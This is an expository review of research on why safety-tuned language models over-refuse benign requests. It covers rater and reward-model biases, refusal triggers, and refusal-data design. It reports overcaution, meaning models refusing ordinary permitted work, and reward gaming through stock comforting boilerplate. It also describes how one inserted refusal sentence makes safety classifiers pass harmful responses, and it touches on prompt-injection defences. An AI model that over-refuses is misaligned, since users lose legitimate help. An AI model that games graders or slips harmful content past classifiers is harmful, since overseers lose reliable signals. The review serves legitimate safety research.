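The best-documented case is from 2022, when Anthropic trained assistants to be both helpful and harmless. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two possible replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help and chose the better reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the *more harmful* reply. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply. This produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons.

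The researchers mostly let the workers decide what counted as harmful. When they later checked a sample, they agreed with the workers only about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

Earlier in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai, Jones and colleagues think the models had over-optimised for harmlessness, because a reply such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on a red-teaming prompt. To score that well, a model only has to learn which requests to refuse.

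Telling harmful prompts from helpfulness prompts seems to have been easy, though being helpful takes much more than that. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave a simple detector their largest model's internal activations and just ten examples of harmful prompts. The detector ranked a random red-teaming prompt as more suspicious than a random helpfulness prompt about 94 percent of the time.

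Asking workers to choose the worse reply added to the problem. If one reply to the burglary request gives instructions and the other is "I can't answer that", the worker chooses the instructions, and the bare refusal goes into the data as the better reply. The next comparison then starts from a conversation in which the assistant has already helped the burglar. A reward model can learn from such data what to avoid, but not what an excellent reply looks like. The researchers had hoped for what they called a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it, but their data contained little from which a model could learn to do this.

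The scores fit this explanation. During reinforcement learning, the model's harmlessness score rose to the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples, while its helpfulness score stayed in the normal range. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts. This changed the relative weight of the two qualities, but not what the harmlessness comparisons rewarded. They also recommended that other developers ask workers for the best reply.

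### Changing the instructions

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) blame evasiveness more directly on the raters' choices. The earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and one objectionable message could make it evasive for the rest of a conversation. They attribute this to crowdworkers having rewarded evasive replies to harmful messages.

For new tests comparing finished models, the researchers told raters to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent of two replies if both were similarly harmless. They did not relabel the old training data, so the reward model for the older type of assistant still rewarded evasiveness, while the raters judging that assistant now penalised evasive replies.

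The change in instructions served as an accidental experiment. Late in training, the older type of assistant did worse on harmlessness in the raters' comparisons, even though its absolute harmfulness, as predicted by a separate model, was falling. The researchers suspect that the assistant was becoming more and more evasive. That seems the most likely explanation, but they had also hired a different crowdworking company for the new tests, so the change in instructions might not account for the whole effect.

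The paper's main proposal was to replace the human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model. For each pair of replies, the labelling model received one of 16 written principles, such as choosing the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. It labelled about 183,000 pairs this way, while people still labelled helpfulness. The resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive" and usually explained its objections.

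With too much training, however, the model became overly harsh or added the same comforting boilerplate to most replies to red-teaming prompts, telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The new reward model evidently gave such phrases high scores even where they made little sense. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help, although they judged this only by reading samples.

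In both cases, the assistants' stock phrases followed the preferences of whatever graded them. Neither paper measured what the models would do after a compliant opening, so their evidence covers the wording of refusals but not whether a model would still refuse partway through a response.

### What users and reward models prefer

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared the preferences of users with those of more recent reward models. In their study, 480 people in the United States made 3,840 judgements of replies to ambiguous questions. Each participant read a question along with a motive to adopt. For example, the motive for asking how to recover deleted messages from a phone might be to help a relative or to expose another person's private conversations.

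GPT-4o wrote five replies to each question. One complied fully, one refused directly, one refused with reasons, and one declined but offered related information, which the paper calls redirection. The fifth, called partial compliance, was on topic but deliberately vague, with no mention that anything was withheld. The table gives the average ratings implied by the paper's regression, on a scale from 1 to 7.

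| Reply | Satisfaction | Ethically appropriate | Transparent | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Refusal with reasons | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

Users thus liked partial compliance best of the four ways of withholding an answer, and direct refusal least.

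The researchers then scored the same kinds of reply using five open reward models and GPT-4o as a judge. They standardised the scores within each model and ranked the replies. Partial compliance often ranked lowest among the ways of withholding an answer. Direct refusal, which users liked least, ranked first with several models when the prompt stated a malicious motive.

The reward models did take the motive into account. On these ambiguous questions, most of them favoured full or partial compliance when the motive was benign, and direct refusals and refusals with reasons when it was malicious. (This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that partial compliance often ranked last in all conditions.) But on a second set of questions that looked harmful on the surface, two of the reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive. Reward models therefore don't all share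 the same preference for refusals, and a developer's choice of reward model could make a big difference.

Zheng and colleagues also classified the replies of nine language models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. When the motive was malicious, these models used partial compliance less than any other strategy. Zheng and colleagues suggest that reward models partly explain this. That's plausible, but they didn't train any model against the six graders, and the nine language models may have learned from quite different rewards.

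Replacing the reward models with user ratings would not solve the problem. Participants preferred full compliance even when their assigned motive was malicious, so a model that maximised their ratings would learn to help users with malicious motives. By the paper's regression estimates, participants with a malicious motive were about 3 points less satisfied with a direct refusal than with full compliance, and rated the refusal about 1.7 points lower for ethical appropriateness.

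This is limited evidence, because the participants were only playing a role and the questions were neutral ones, such as how vaccines work. The researchers had also screened every reply for harmful content, so full compliance never meant giving dangerous instructions, and people might well judge a real burglary guide differently.

Partial compliance is also a problematic training target. Participants rated the vague reply about as transparent as the refusal that gave its reasons, even though the vague reply hid the fact that it left something out. Human raters, like reward models, can reward a reply for the impression it makes.

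### Reward models trained on the start of a response

If raters mostly react to how a response begins, a reward model should learn nearly as much from beginnings as from whole responses. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a reward model on comparisons in which both responses had their ends cut off, then evaluating it on complete responses. The reward model started from Gemma 2B, and the main dataset, from Skywork, contained about 80,000 comparisons.

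The test was RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which a reward model should score the better response higher. The table shows the percentage of pairs the model ranked correctly, overall and in three of the benchmark's four parts.

| Part of each response kept | Overall | Safety | Chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9 | 82.2 | 80.7 | 70.4 |
| First 50% | 75.9 | 80.7 | 73.2 | 77.7 |
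| First 40% | 76.4 | 79.5 | 70.4 | 81.0 |
| First 33% | 70.0 | 81.6 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| First 25% | 69.9 | 80.3 | 59.8 | 74.5 |

The first 40 percent of each response gave slightly better overall accuracy than the full text, 76.35 against 75.85 percent. The gain came from a large rise in reasoning accuracy, which outweighed a fall of about ten points in chat. Safety accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

The last row, where the reward model saw only the first quarter of each response, matters more for refusals. Safety accuracy stayed within two points of its original value, while chat accuracy dropped by 21 points. In this dataset, the beginnings of the responses contained nearly everything the reward model needed for the safety test.

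Other datasets gave less striking results. Keeping only the first quarter lowered safety accuracy from 74.2 to 67.6 percent with the UltraFeedback data, and from 67.3 to 60.8 percent with data from RLHFlow. Qi, Qiu and colleagues also used comparisons of responses that people had written, to check whether the pattern comes from the way language models generate text. With those, accuracy fell from 79.1 to 75.9 percent.

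A quarter of a response is also much longer than a refusal opening. For the 325-token Llama 2 refusal mentioned earlier, it would be about 81 tokens, enough for the refusal statement and some of the rationale. The researchers also always kept the beginning of a response and never only the end. If the last quarter alone had worked as well, that would suggest the preference signal is repeated throughout a response rather than concentrated at the start. Refusals could easily repeat the signal this way, since nearly any sentence in one shows that the model is refusing.

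RewardBench's safety test has a related weakness. Some of its pairs set a proper refusal against a harmful answer, and others, taken from XSTest, set a helpful answer to a safe question against an unnecessary refusal. The second kind catches reward models that always prefer refusals. But in both kinds, the first few words usually reveal which response refuses, so a reward model can score well by using those words and classifying whether the request deserved a refusal. It doesn't have to distinguish a thoughtful refusal from a bare one, or detect a response that starts by refusing and then gives the instructions anyway.

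The truncation study therefore shows that ordinary comparison data and a standard benchmark do not require a reward model to use the later parts of a response. It does not show whether reward models trained on full responses ignore those parts. One way to test this is to change the wording of a response while keeping its harmful content the same.

### Classifiers that take a refusal as proof of safety

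Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) did this with safety classifiers in *When Refusal Looks Safe*. These models read a request and a response and label the response harmful or harmless. Companies use them to filter what a chatbot shows its users, and developers can also use their labels as a reward.

The researchers first examined two training datasets. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful requests were refusals, and all of these were labelled "harmless". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled "harmful". One would expect this if developers get their harmless examples from models that refuse and their harmful ones from models that don't. Such data contains almost no harmful refusals, so a classifier trained on it can label any response with refusal wording "harmless" and make few errors on that data.

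To test for this shortcut, the researchers inserted one ordinary refusal sentence into known harmful responses without changing the rest. They tried three refusal sentences and three control sentences that did not refuse. They counted how many responses each classifier relabelled from "harmful" to "harmless" with at least one of the three refusal sentences. The table shows the results for five of the nine classifiers, with the sentence at the start of the response.

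| Classifier | Training data | Changed by refusal sentence | Changed by control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Safety Reasoning 4B | Aegis2-derived | 4.9% | 3.6% |

These percentages are shares of all 282 harmful responses in the test, including those that a classifier had already missed. WildGuard caught only 67.4 percent of the original responses, so a refusal sentence could overturn more than half of its correct verdicts.

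The control sentences show that not every added sentence affects WildGuard this much. The effect also depended on meaning. A more complete refusal changed more verdicts than a fragment of one, and a fragment with some of the same words but no refusal changed none.

The two classifiers trained on Aegis2 data were barely affected. That dataset includes 5,200 added synthetic safe responses, many of which explain a danger or redirect the user, so its safe responses do not always look like standard refusals. This suggests that more varied training data help, but the classifiers also differed in other ways, and nobody has retrained the same model with and without the added responses. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data are unpublished, relied on the shortcut to varying degrees. Smaller versions of a classifier usually relied on it more than larger ones.

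The position of the refusal sentence mattered much less for this shortcut than for shallow alignment. On a second test set, a refusal sentence at the start changed WildGuard's verdict on 55 percent of the harmful responses, and one at the very end changed it on 59 percent.

The classifiers were not simply mistaking the altered responses for refusals. Five of them also judge separately whether a response is a refusal. When a refusal sentence changed the harm verdict of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, its refusal verdict changed in the same direction only 19 percent of the time. In most of the other cases, it called a response harmless without changing its refusal verdict to yes.

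Feng and colleagues also reduced the classifiers' reliance on the shortcut without retraining. They searched for the attention heads and neurons responsible for it and switched them off. These made up between 0.7 and 8.6 percent of all heads and neurons in the seven classifiers they treated. On the first test set, the average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.4 to 3.4 percent while ordinary accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that a classifier doesn't need the shortcut to be accurate.

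### If such a classifier supplies the reward

The study tested classifiers as filters and did not train a language model against one. The formula for the best solution under a KL penalty gives some idea of what such training could do.

In a mixed reply, the model says it won't help and then explains, for example, how to get through a neighbour's door. If the classifier labels this reply harmless and the reward measures only safety, the mixed reply and a plain refusal both get the maximum reward. Training then makes both more common at the expense of open compliance, but doesn't change the ratio between them. A model that almost never wrote mixed replies before training would therefore still write far more plain refusals than mixed replies afterwards.

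The danger is greater when the reward also counts helpfulness, as in OpenAI's product of a helpfulness score and a safety score. Say that a plain refusal scores 0.2 for helpfulness and a mixed reply 0.9, and that the classifier gives both a safety score of 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best solution multiplies the ratio of mixed replies to plain refusals by

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{0.9-0.2}{0.1}\Big)=e^{7}\approx 1{,}100$$

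If the reference model writes one mixed reply for every thousand plain refusals, the optimal model writes slightly more mixed replies than plain refusals. In practice, the model would have to produce enough mixed replies during training for them to be reinforced, and the helpfulness grader would have to score them highly. Feng and colleagues did not test graders that check responses against a written policy, as OpenAI's safety grader does.

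A flawed classifier would also move the harm horizon later in the reply. If a closing refusal can change the verdict on a reply that has already given full burglary instructions, even the last sentence gets a consistent training signal. But the model then learns to apologise after giving the instructions, which makes the reply no safer. A late signal is useful only if the grader rewards the model for actually stopping.

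### Does refusing predict what raters prefer?

One recent analysis seems to point the other way. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained reward models to predict which of two responses people had preferred, and tested whether four simple measurements improved the predictions. Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The best model scored 0.74 from the text alone. Adding whether each response was a refusal raised this to 0.76, the smallest gain of the four. Response length raised it to 0.77, similarity to the prompt to 0.79 and a toxicity score to 0.80. They report that each measurement had only a weak effect by itself.

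Raters could still have made Anthropic's assistants evasive, even though Oprea and Bâra found that refusing hardly affects which response people prefer. Their data are the comparisons that Anthropic released from that project, and they appear to have pooled the helpfulness and red-teaming parts, where refusing should have opposite effects. Suppose a refusal wins 80 percent of the time against an answer to a red-teaming prompt, and loses 80 percent of the time against an answer to an ordinary request. With equal numbers of both, refusals would win half of all comparisons and look irrelevant, even though refusing strongly affected the result in each part.

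Pooling is a weaker objection to the 0.02 gain in AUC, because the reward model could combine the refusal measurement with information from the request. A simpler explanation for that gain is that the model's input already included both responses, and a sentence such as "I can't answer that" is easy to recognise. The added measurement could improve predictions only where the model had failed to detect a refusal or had weighted it wrongly, so the gain could be small even if refusals matter a great deal.

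One of the paper's example pairs illustrates the problem Bai, Jones and colleagues described. A user asks for pranks to play on a "nerd" at school. The preferred response suggests tricking a gullible person into handing over a wallet or phone, and the rejected one suggests filling a locker with dog excrement. A reward model can learn from this pair which response is less bad, but not what a good response would be. A better test of whether raters favoured refusals would count how often they chose the refusal in red-teaming pairs where only one response refuses.

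## How refusal examples tie refusal to harmless wording

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. Someone who wants to get through a neighbour's locked front door, for example, uses nearly the same words as someone who wants to fit a new lock. Each supervised training example pairs the whole request with a refusal without marking which words justify it, so a model can learn to associate refusal with any of them. Tests that contain only harmful requests don't reveal this, because a model that refuses whenever it sees "front door" also refuses the harmful request.

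### Refusal triggers

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) use "refusal trigger" to mean harmless wording that a model has learned to associate with refusing. To find possible triggers, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests, changing only what made them harmful. One request asked for the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. The rewrite asked how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". The researchers kept only the rewrites that GPT-4o answered helpfully.

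They then trained models to refuse the original harmful requests, and measured how often the models also refused the harmless rewrites. The training loss was a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{refusals}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{harmless}}$$

The model learns only from refusals when $\alpha=1$, while at $\alpha=0.2$ four-fifths of the weight goes to ordinary instructions with helpful answers. GPT-4o also produced a paraphrase of each rewrite, a version with one element missing, and a loose version, to vary how closely the requests resemble those used in training. The loose version of the filing-cabinet request is only a question about how to get documents safely from an office.

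The table gives the percentage of harmless requests that the models refused. The first three columns of figures are for supervised tuning of an "uncensored" Llama 3 8B, a version that seldom refuses. The last three are for the Llama 2 7B chat model, which the researchers trained on recovery examples.

| Harmless request | Llama 3, before | Refusals only | With ordinary data | Llama 2, before | Recovery examples only | With ordinary data |
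|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 3.63 | 100.00 | 71.37 | 22.18 | 94.73 | 66.94 |
| Paraphrase | 3.23 | 100.00 | 70.56 | 16.63 | 94.35 | 66.13 |
| One element missing | 3.21 | 99.60 | 64.26 | 14.86 | 91.97 | 62.25 |
| Loose version | 2.01 | 96.39 | 45.38 | 3.21 | 61.85 | 31.73 |

After training on refusals alone, the Llama 3 model refused all of the rewrites, up from 3.63 percent. But it also refused 96 percent of the loose versions, so it had probably learned to refuse almost anything. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model tied refusal to particular wording.

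In the more informative runs, which used ordinary data, the model refused 71.37 percent of the rewrites and 45.38 percent of the loose versions, so it refused more often when a request shared more harmless content with the training requests. Recovery examples gave the same pattern. They change where the refusal appears in the response but not the request itself, so there is little reason to expect them to remove a cue shortcut.

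Xue and colleagues also found that, in the Llama 2 model's internal representations, the ordinary user questions it refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. This fits their account, but the triggers resemble the harmful requests by design, so the refused questions may simply have been closer to the harmful requests.

### How a refusal spreads to other requests

Training on one request changes a model's answers to others because they all depend on the same parameters. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, use a formula from Ren and Sutherland's work on learning dynamics to describe how much. Suppose one small update trains the model to start its reply to request $x$ with token $y$. For a different request $x'$, the log-probabilities of the first token change by approximately

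$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y),\qquad K(x',x)=\nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $G$ is $p-e_y$, the gap between the model's prediction for $x$ and the training token. The matrix $K$ compares the gradients of the token scores $z$ for the two requests. If the same parameters affect both sets of scores in the same way, $K$ is large and the update carries over from $x$ to $x'$. The matrix $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities.

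A made-up model shows the effect with three features: asking for help, mentioning a locked door, and involving someone else's home. Its refusal score is the sum of the weights of the features a request has. The burglary request has all three features, the locked-out homeowner's request has the first two, and a request for help with a poem has only the first. The gradient of the score with respect to the weights is the list of features, so the similarity between two requests is the number of features they share. An update that raises the burglary request's refusal score therefore raises the homeowner's by two-thirds as much and the poem request's by one-third as much.

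Suppose all the weights start at zero, and training continues until the score is 4 for each refused example and −4 for each answered one. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the scores into these chances of refusing:

| Training examples | Burglary | Homeowner | Poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary refused | 98% | 94% | 79% |
| Burglary refused, poem answered | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| Burglary refused, homeowner answered | 98% | 2% | 12% |

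Training the model to answer the poem request teaches it that asking for help is no reason to refuse, but it still treats a locked door as just as strong a reason to refuse as someone else's home. Training it to answer the homeowner instead stops both the request for help and the locked door from counting towards a refusal. The model then mostly answers the poem request too, even though it wasn't trained on it. In this example, training on one harmless request that closely matches the harmful one makes the model more likely to answer the homeowner than training on any number of poem requests.

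Real models have far too many parameters to compute $K$ in full, so Lu and colleagues approximated it using the most likely tokens and a subset of the parameters. They took 25 harmful requests and 25 harmless ones with alarming wording from XSTest, and added 25 ordinary instructions. The similarity between the harmful requests and the harmless ones with alarming wording was high at the start of safety tuning and stayed about the same throughout, so standard tuning evidently did little to separate them.

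Consistent with this, the models' refusal rates for harmful requests and for alarming ones rose together during tuning. In the smallest model, even the probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10 percent for part of the training.

The similarity figure is limited because it measures only the size of $K$. A large value means that training on one request strongly affects the other, but that effect could in principle make a refusal less likely. Lu and colleagues also found that alarming requests were more similar to ordinary instructions than ordinary instructions were to each other, and could only suggest that some imperfection in pretraining was the cause. The explanation therefore depends on the refusal rates at least as much as on the similarity figures.

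### Matched harmless examples

If refusal spreads through similarity, the harmless examples in the training data should resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues tested this by replacing about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset with 248 examples they generated from the triggers. The table shows the results for the uncensored Llama 3 model. The first four rows give the percentage of harmless requests it refused. The last three give the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests it did not refuse.

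| Test | Before tuning | Refusals and Alpaca | Refusals and matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala, ordinary user questions | 5 | 57.22 | 21.11 |
| JailbreakBench, harmless part | 10 | 96 | 56 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0 | 95.75 | 0.99 |
| OR-Bench, hard part | 16.83 | 99.85 | 59.21 |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful | 85.71 | 1.36 | 7.95 |
| JailbreakBench, harmful part | 80 | 0 | 3 |
| HEx-PHI, harmful | 84.55 | 0 | 2.12 |

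The matched examples led to far less over-refusal than Alpaca did. In Xue and colleagues' figures, this model still refused more often than before tuning on every harmless test, and much more often on the harder ones, although they write that refusals fell below the level before tuning. It refused more than half of the harmless JailbreakBench requests.

The matched examples also left the model more vulnerable to attack, with a success rate of 7.95 percent on SORRY-Bench compared with 1.36 percent with Alpaca. The gap was wider under reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward, at 25.33 versus 8.22 percent. In that setting, the matched examples cut refusals on the hard part of OR-Bench from 98.48 to 57.09 percent, so whether fewer refusals justify the higher attack success depends on what the model is for.

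It seems the match must be very close. When the researchers built the harmless training examples from rewrites with one element missing, the model refused 54.56 percent of the Koala questions, almost as many as with Alpaca. Attack success on SORRY-Bench fell to 3.46 percent.

Refusal triggers don't easily explain the result for school mathematics, where the model trained with Alpaca refused nearly every problem. Xue and colleagues point out that words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" are alarming in some contexts and routine in code. That might explain why the same model refused 99.1 percent of a set of database questions, but school mathematics problems have little in common with harmful requests. The model had apparently learned to refuse very broadly, and some of the refusals that the matched examples corrected may not have been reactions to triggers.

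All of these figures also come from searching replies for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". A reply that apologises and then helps counts as a refusal, and one that declines in other words counts as an answer, or as a successful attack if the request was harmful. The differences between training sets are too large to be explained entirely by these miscounts. The miscounts matter more for the measured loss of safety, which was only a few percentage points in supervised tuning.

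### Separating the requests before tuning

Lu and colleagues don't change the refusal data but add a short stage before safety tuning. They give the model 250 harmless requests from XSTest that sound alarming and 500 harmful ones, and apply a contrastive loss to their vectors at a middle layer. The loss pulls vectors from the same group together and pushes vectors from different groups apart, with the strongest push on the pairs hardest to separate. They then run ordinary supervised tuning on 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses.

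They compared this with standard tuning, and with a version that added the 250 XSTest requests, with helpful answers, to the tuning data. They used the five most common tests for over-refusal. The table gives the percentage of harmless requests that Qwen2.5 7B answered.

| Test | Requests | Origin | Standard tuning | XSTest requests added | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | Written by hand | 66 | 74 | 93 |
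| CoCoNot | 379 | Hand-written seeds, expanded with GPT-4 | 87 | 89 | 96 |
| OR-Bench | 1,319 | Mixtral, from toxic seed words | 34 | 53 | 71 |
| OKTest | 300 | GPT-4, with human review | 87 | 85 | 94 |
| PHTest | 3,269 | Automated search for refused prompts | 80 | 83 | 91 |

The model had already seen the XSTest requests in the contrastive stage, so XSTest wasn't a fair test. The gains on the other four tests are better evidence, especially the rise from 34 to 71 percent on OR-Bench. The share of safe responses to harmful requests barely fell, from 95 percent with standard tuning to 94 percent with the contrastive stage.

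Llama 3 8B improved similarly, from 59 to 85 percent on OR-Bench, while its share of safe responses fell from 93 to 91 percent. It also lost some general ability, with accuracy on OpenBookQA, a test of science knowledge, dropping from 45 to 39 percent. The refusal tests also used a keyword filter, but GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 judged the smallest model's replies and likewise found fewer refusals with the contrastive stage on all five tests.

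Adding harmless requests to the tuning data worked less well here than for Xue and colleagues. One likely reason is that the XSTest questions were not written to match the harmful requests in this training set. They also made up only about 1 percent of the tuning data, whereas Xue's loss gave the harmless examples a separate weight.

Lu and colleagues try to prove that pushing the vectors apart must reduce the gradient similarity, but one step is invalid. They show that A ≤ B and B ≥ C, then conclude that A ≤ C, which does not follow. They did measure a substantial drop in similarity after the contrastive stage, so the method may well work for the reason they give, but the support for this is empirical.

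### Changing the refusal instead of the request

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, kept the training requests fixed and changed only the form of the responses. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests, and had a larger Llama model rewrite the 256 responses in several ways. Some rewrites put the refusal statement first, in the middle or last, while others gave only a rationale. For a request about making counterfeit money, for example, the rationale explains that counterfeiting is illegal and carries serious penalties, but doesn't state that the model won't help. A generic version of the rationale refers only to "this kind of behavior" instead of naming counterfeiting.

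The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama 3.1 8B complied with. The XSTest and OKTest requests are harmless, and the AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct requests are harmful.

| Form of the training response | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement first, then rationale | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Statement in the middle | 58 | 52 | 3 | 3 |
| Statement last | 60 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
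| Statement alone | 48 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| Rationale alone | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Rationale alone, generic | 66 | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| Rationale alone, naming the request | 80 | 72 | 4 | 5 |

Moving the refusal statement from the start to the end raised compliance with the harmless XSTest questions from 39 to 60 percent. Removing the statement raised compliance to 71 percent, and using a rationale that named the requested action raised it to 80 percent. The other three models, from the Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, also complied much more often with harmless requests after training on rationales alone.

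Compliance with harmful requests changed little. On MaliciousInstruct, it rose from 2 to 6 percent with the rationale alone, or from 0 to 2 percent when GPT-5.1 was the judge. On four tests that include jailbreak attempts, it averaged 20 percent with the rationale alone and 21 percent with the statement first. These tests vary the request but not the start of the reply, so they don't show whether such a model would stop if its reply began with "Sure, here is how".

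Response length doesn't explain the difference. Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, which made the training responses about as long as the refusal statements. Models trained on these shortened rationales still answered many more harmless requests than models trained on the statements.

Kim and Kim, like *DeShortcut-Align*, distinguish a request's intent from its surface patterns. They argue that if the same boilerplate follows every harmful request, the model connects the boilerplate with the surface patterns. To look for signs of this, they blanked out one token of a request at a time and recorded how the model's uncertainty about the first word of its response changed. With the refusal statement first, they judged that the model depended mainly on a risky word in 48 of 79 XSTest questions and on meaningful content in 7. With the rationale alone, they judged that it depended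 on meaningful content in 78.

In their most revealing experiment, they added "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every rationale. The phrase has nothing to do with refusing, yet compliance on XSTest dropped from 71 to 44 percent, nearly as low as with a real refusal statement. Replacing the usual refusal statement with 15 different wordings raised compliance from 39 to 55 percent. So a large part of the problem seems to be that the safety responses all begin the same way, not that they begin with an apology.

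The formula that Lu and colleagues use would explain this. If every harmful example has the same first token, $G$ raises that token's score each time, and the updates add together for any request that resembles those examples. Rationales begin in many different ways, so their updates are spread over many tokens. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Kim and Kim found the same pattern without any training. They put two example refusals in the prompt of the Llama base model. It complied with 81 percent of the XSTest questions when the examples contained only rationales, and 52 percent when they began with a refusal statement.

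In a final experiment, Kim and Kim added the refusal statement only to training responses whose request contained a particular word. They tested each model on 50 harmless questions containing that word. Compliance fell from 88 to 72 percent for "shoot" and from 64 to 52 percent for "steal", but changed little for most other words. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can learn to associate a refusal statement with a single word.

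When refusal statements went with "money", compliance with the money questions fell from 60 to 36 percent. This looks like the most dramatic result, but most of the fall is not specific to "money", because compliance with the same questions also fell to 42 percent in all four models whose refusal statements went with a different word. The remaining 6 points amount to three questions out of 50.

### The same shortcuts in defences against prompt injection

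Other safety data has this problem too. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes, such as a web page, to make the model do something its user didn't ask for. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies StruQ and SecAlign, two methods of fine-tuning a model to resist such instructions.

The training data for these defences often puts the attack late in the prompt. Li and colleagues placed two harmless exam questions in one prompt to test whether the models had learned to refuse the later one because of its position. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Llama 3 without a defence refused 0.5 percent of the first questions and 4 percent of the second ones. With StruQ, it refused 6 and 90 percent. With SecAlign, it refused 3.5 and 34 percent, while a Mistral model with SecAlign refused 1.1 and 89.6 percent.

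The evidence on trigger words is weaker for these fine-tuned models. Li and colleagues report that a single trigger word raises refusals by 40 to 50 percentage points in both fine-tuned models and separate filters, but only two of the filters show increases that large. ProtectAI's filter rejected 13.8 percent of ordinary harmless prompts and 53.9 percent of harmless prompts with words typical of attacks. The corresponding rates were 0 and 15.9 percent for Llama 3 with SecAlign, and 0.1 and 0 percent for Mistral with SecAlign.

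The two sets of prompts also differed in other ways, so removing the trigger words from the same prompts is a better test. When Li and colleagues did this for the filters, ProtectAI's rejection rate fell from 53.9 to 23.8 percent. LakeraGuard's fell only from 58.5 to 47.7 percent, so most of its rejections did not depend on the trigger words.

Li and colleagues expect a shortcut when a surface feature $\phi(x)$ carries far more information about the training label $z$ than the intent of the prompt does:

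$$I(\phi(x);z)\gg I(\mathrm{intent}(x);z)$$

A model can learn a shortcut for refusing when a surface feature of the request predicts the refusal label nearly as well as the user's intent does and is easier to learn. Models learn such shortcuts even when intent fully determines the label and no feature can carry more information about it. In refusal data, an alarming word or a familiar turn of phrase can easily meet both conditions.

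### Over-refusal in current models

Most of these experiments used small open models and a few hundred safety examples. Deployed models do much better on the older tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 5,914 benign prompts, mostly from over-refusal tests, and found that they refused so few prompts from the older tests that there was hardly any room left to improve.

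Harder tests still produce refusals, though not all of them come from the model itself. On the hard part of OR-Bench, Jordan found that Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2 percent of the prompts, and that a separate classifier blocked 17.4 percent before the model could answer. Retraining the model on better refusal examples would not change how many prompts the classifier blocks. Jordan also found that keyword matching counts some answers as refusals and misses some real refusals, which is another reason to treat small differences in the earlier experiments with caution.

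In developers' own tests, models rarely refuse benign requests. Anthropic describes Opus 5's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety* quotes a rate of 0.23 percent for Opus 4.5, up from 0.05 percent for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5 mainly over-refused in areas such as chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, where harmless questions share the most vocabulary with harmful ones.

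Recent models still show a trade-off between safety and avoiding needless refusals. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but refused more harmless requests related to cybersecurity.

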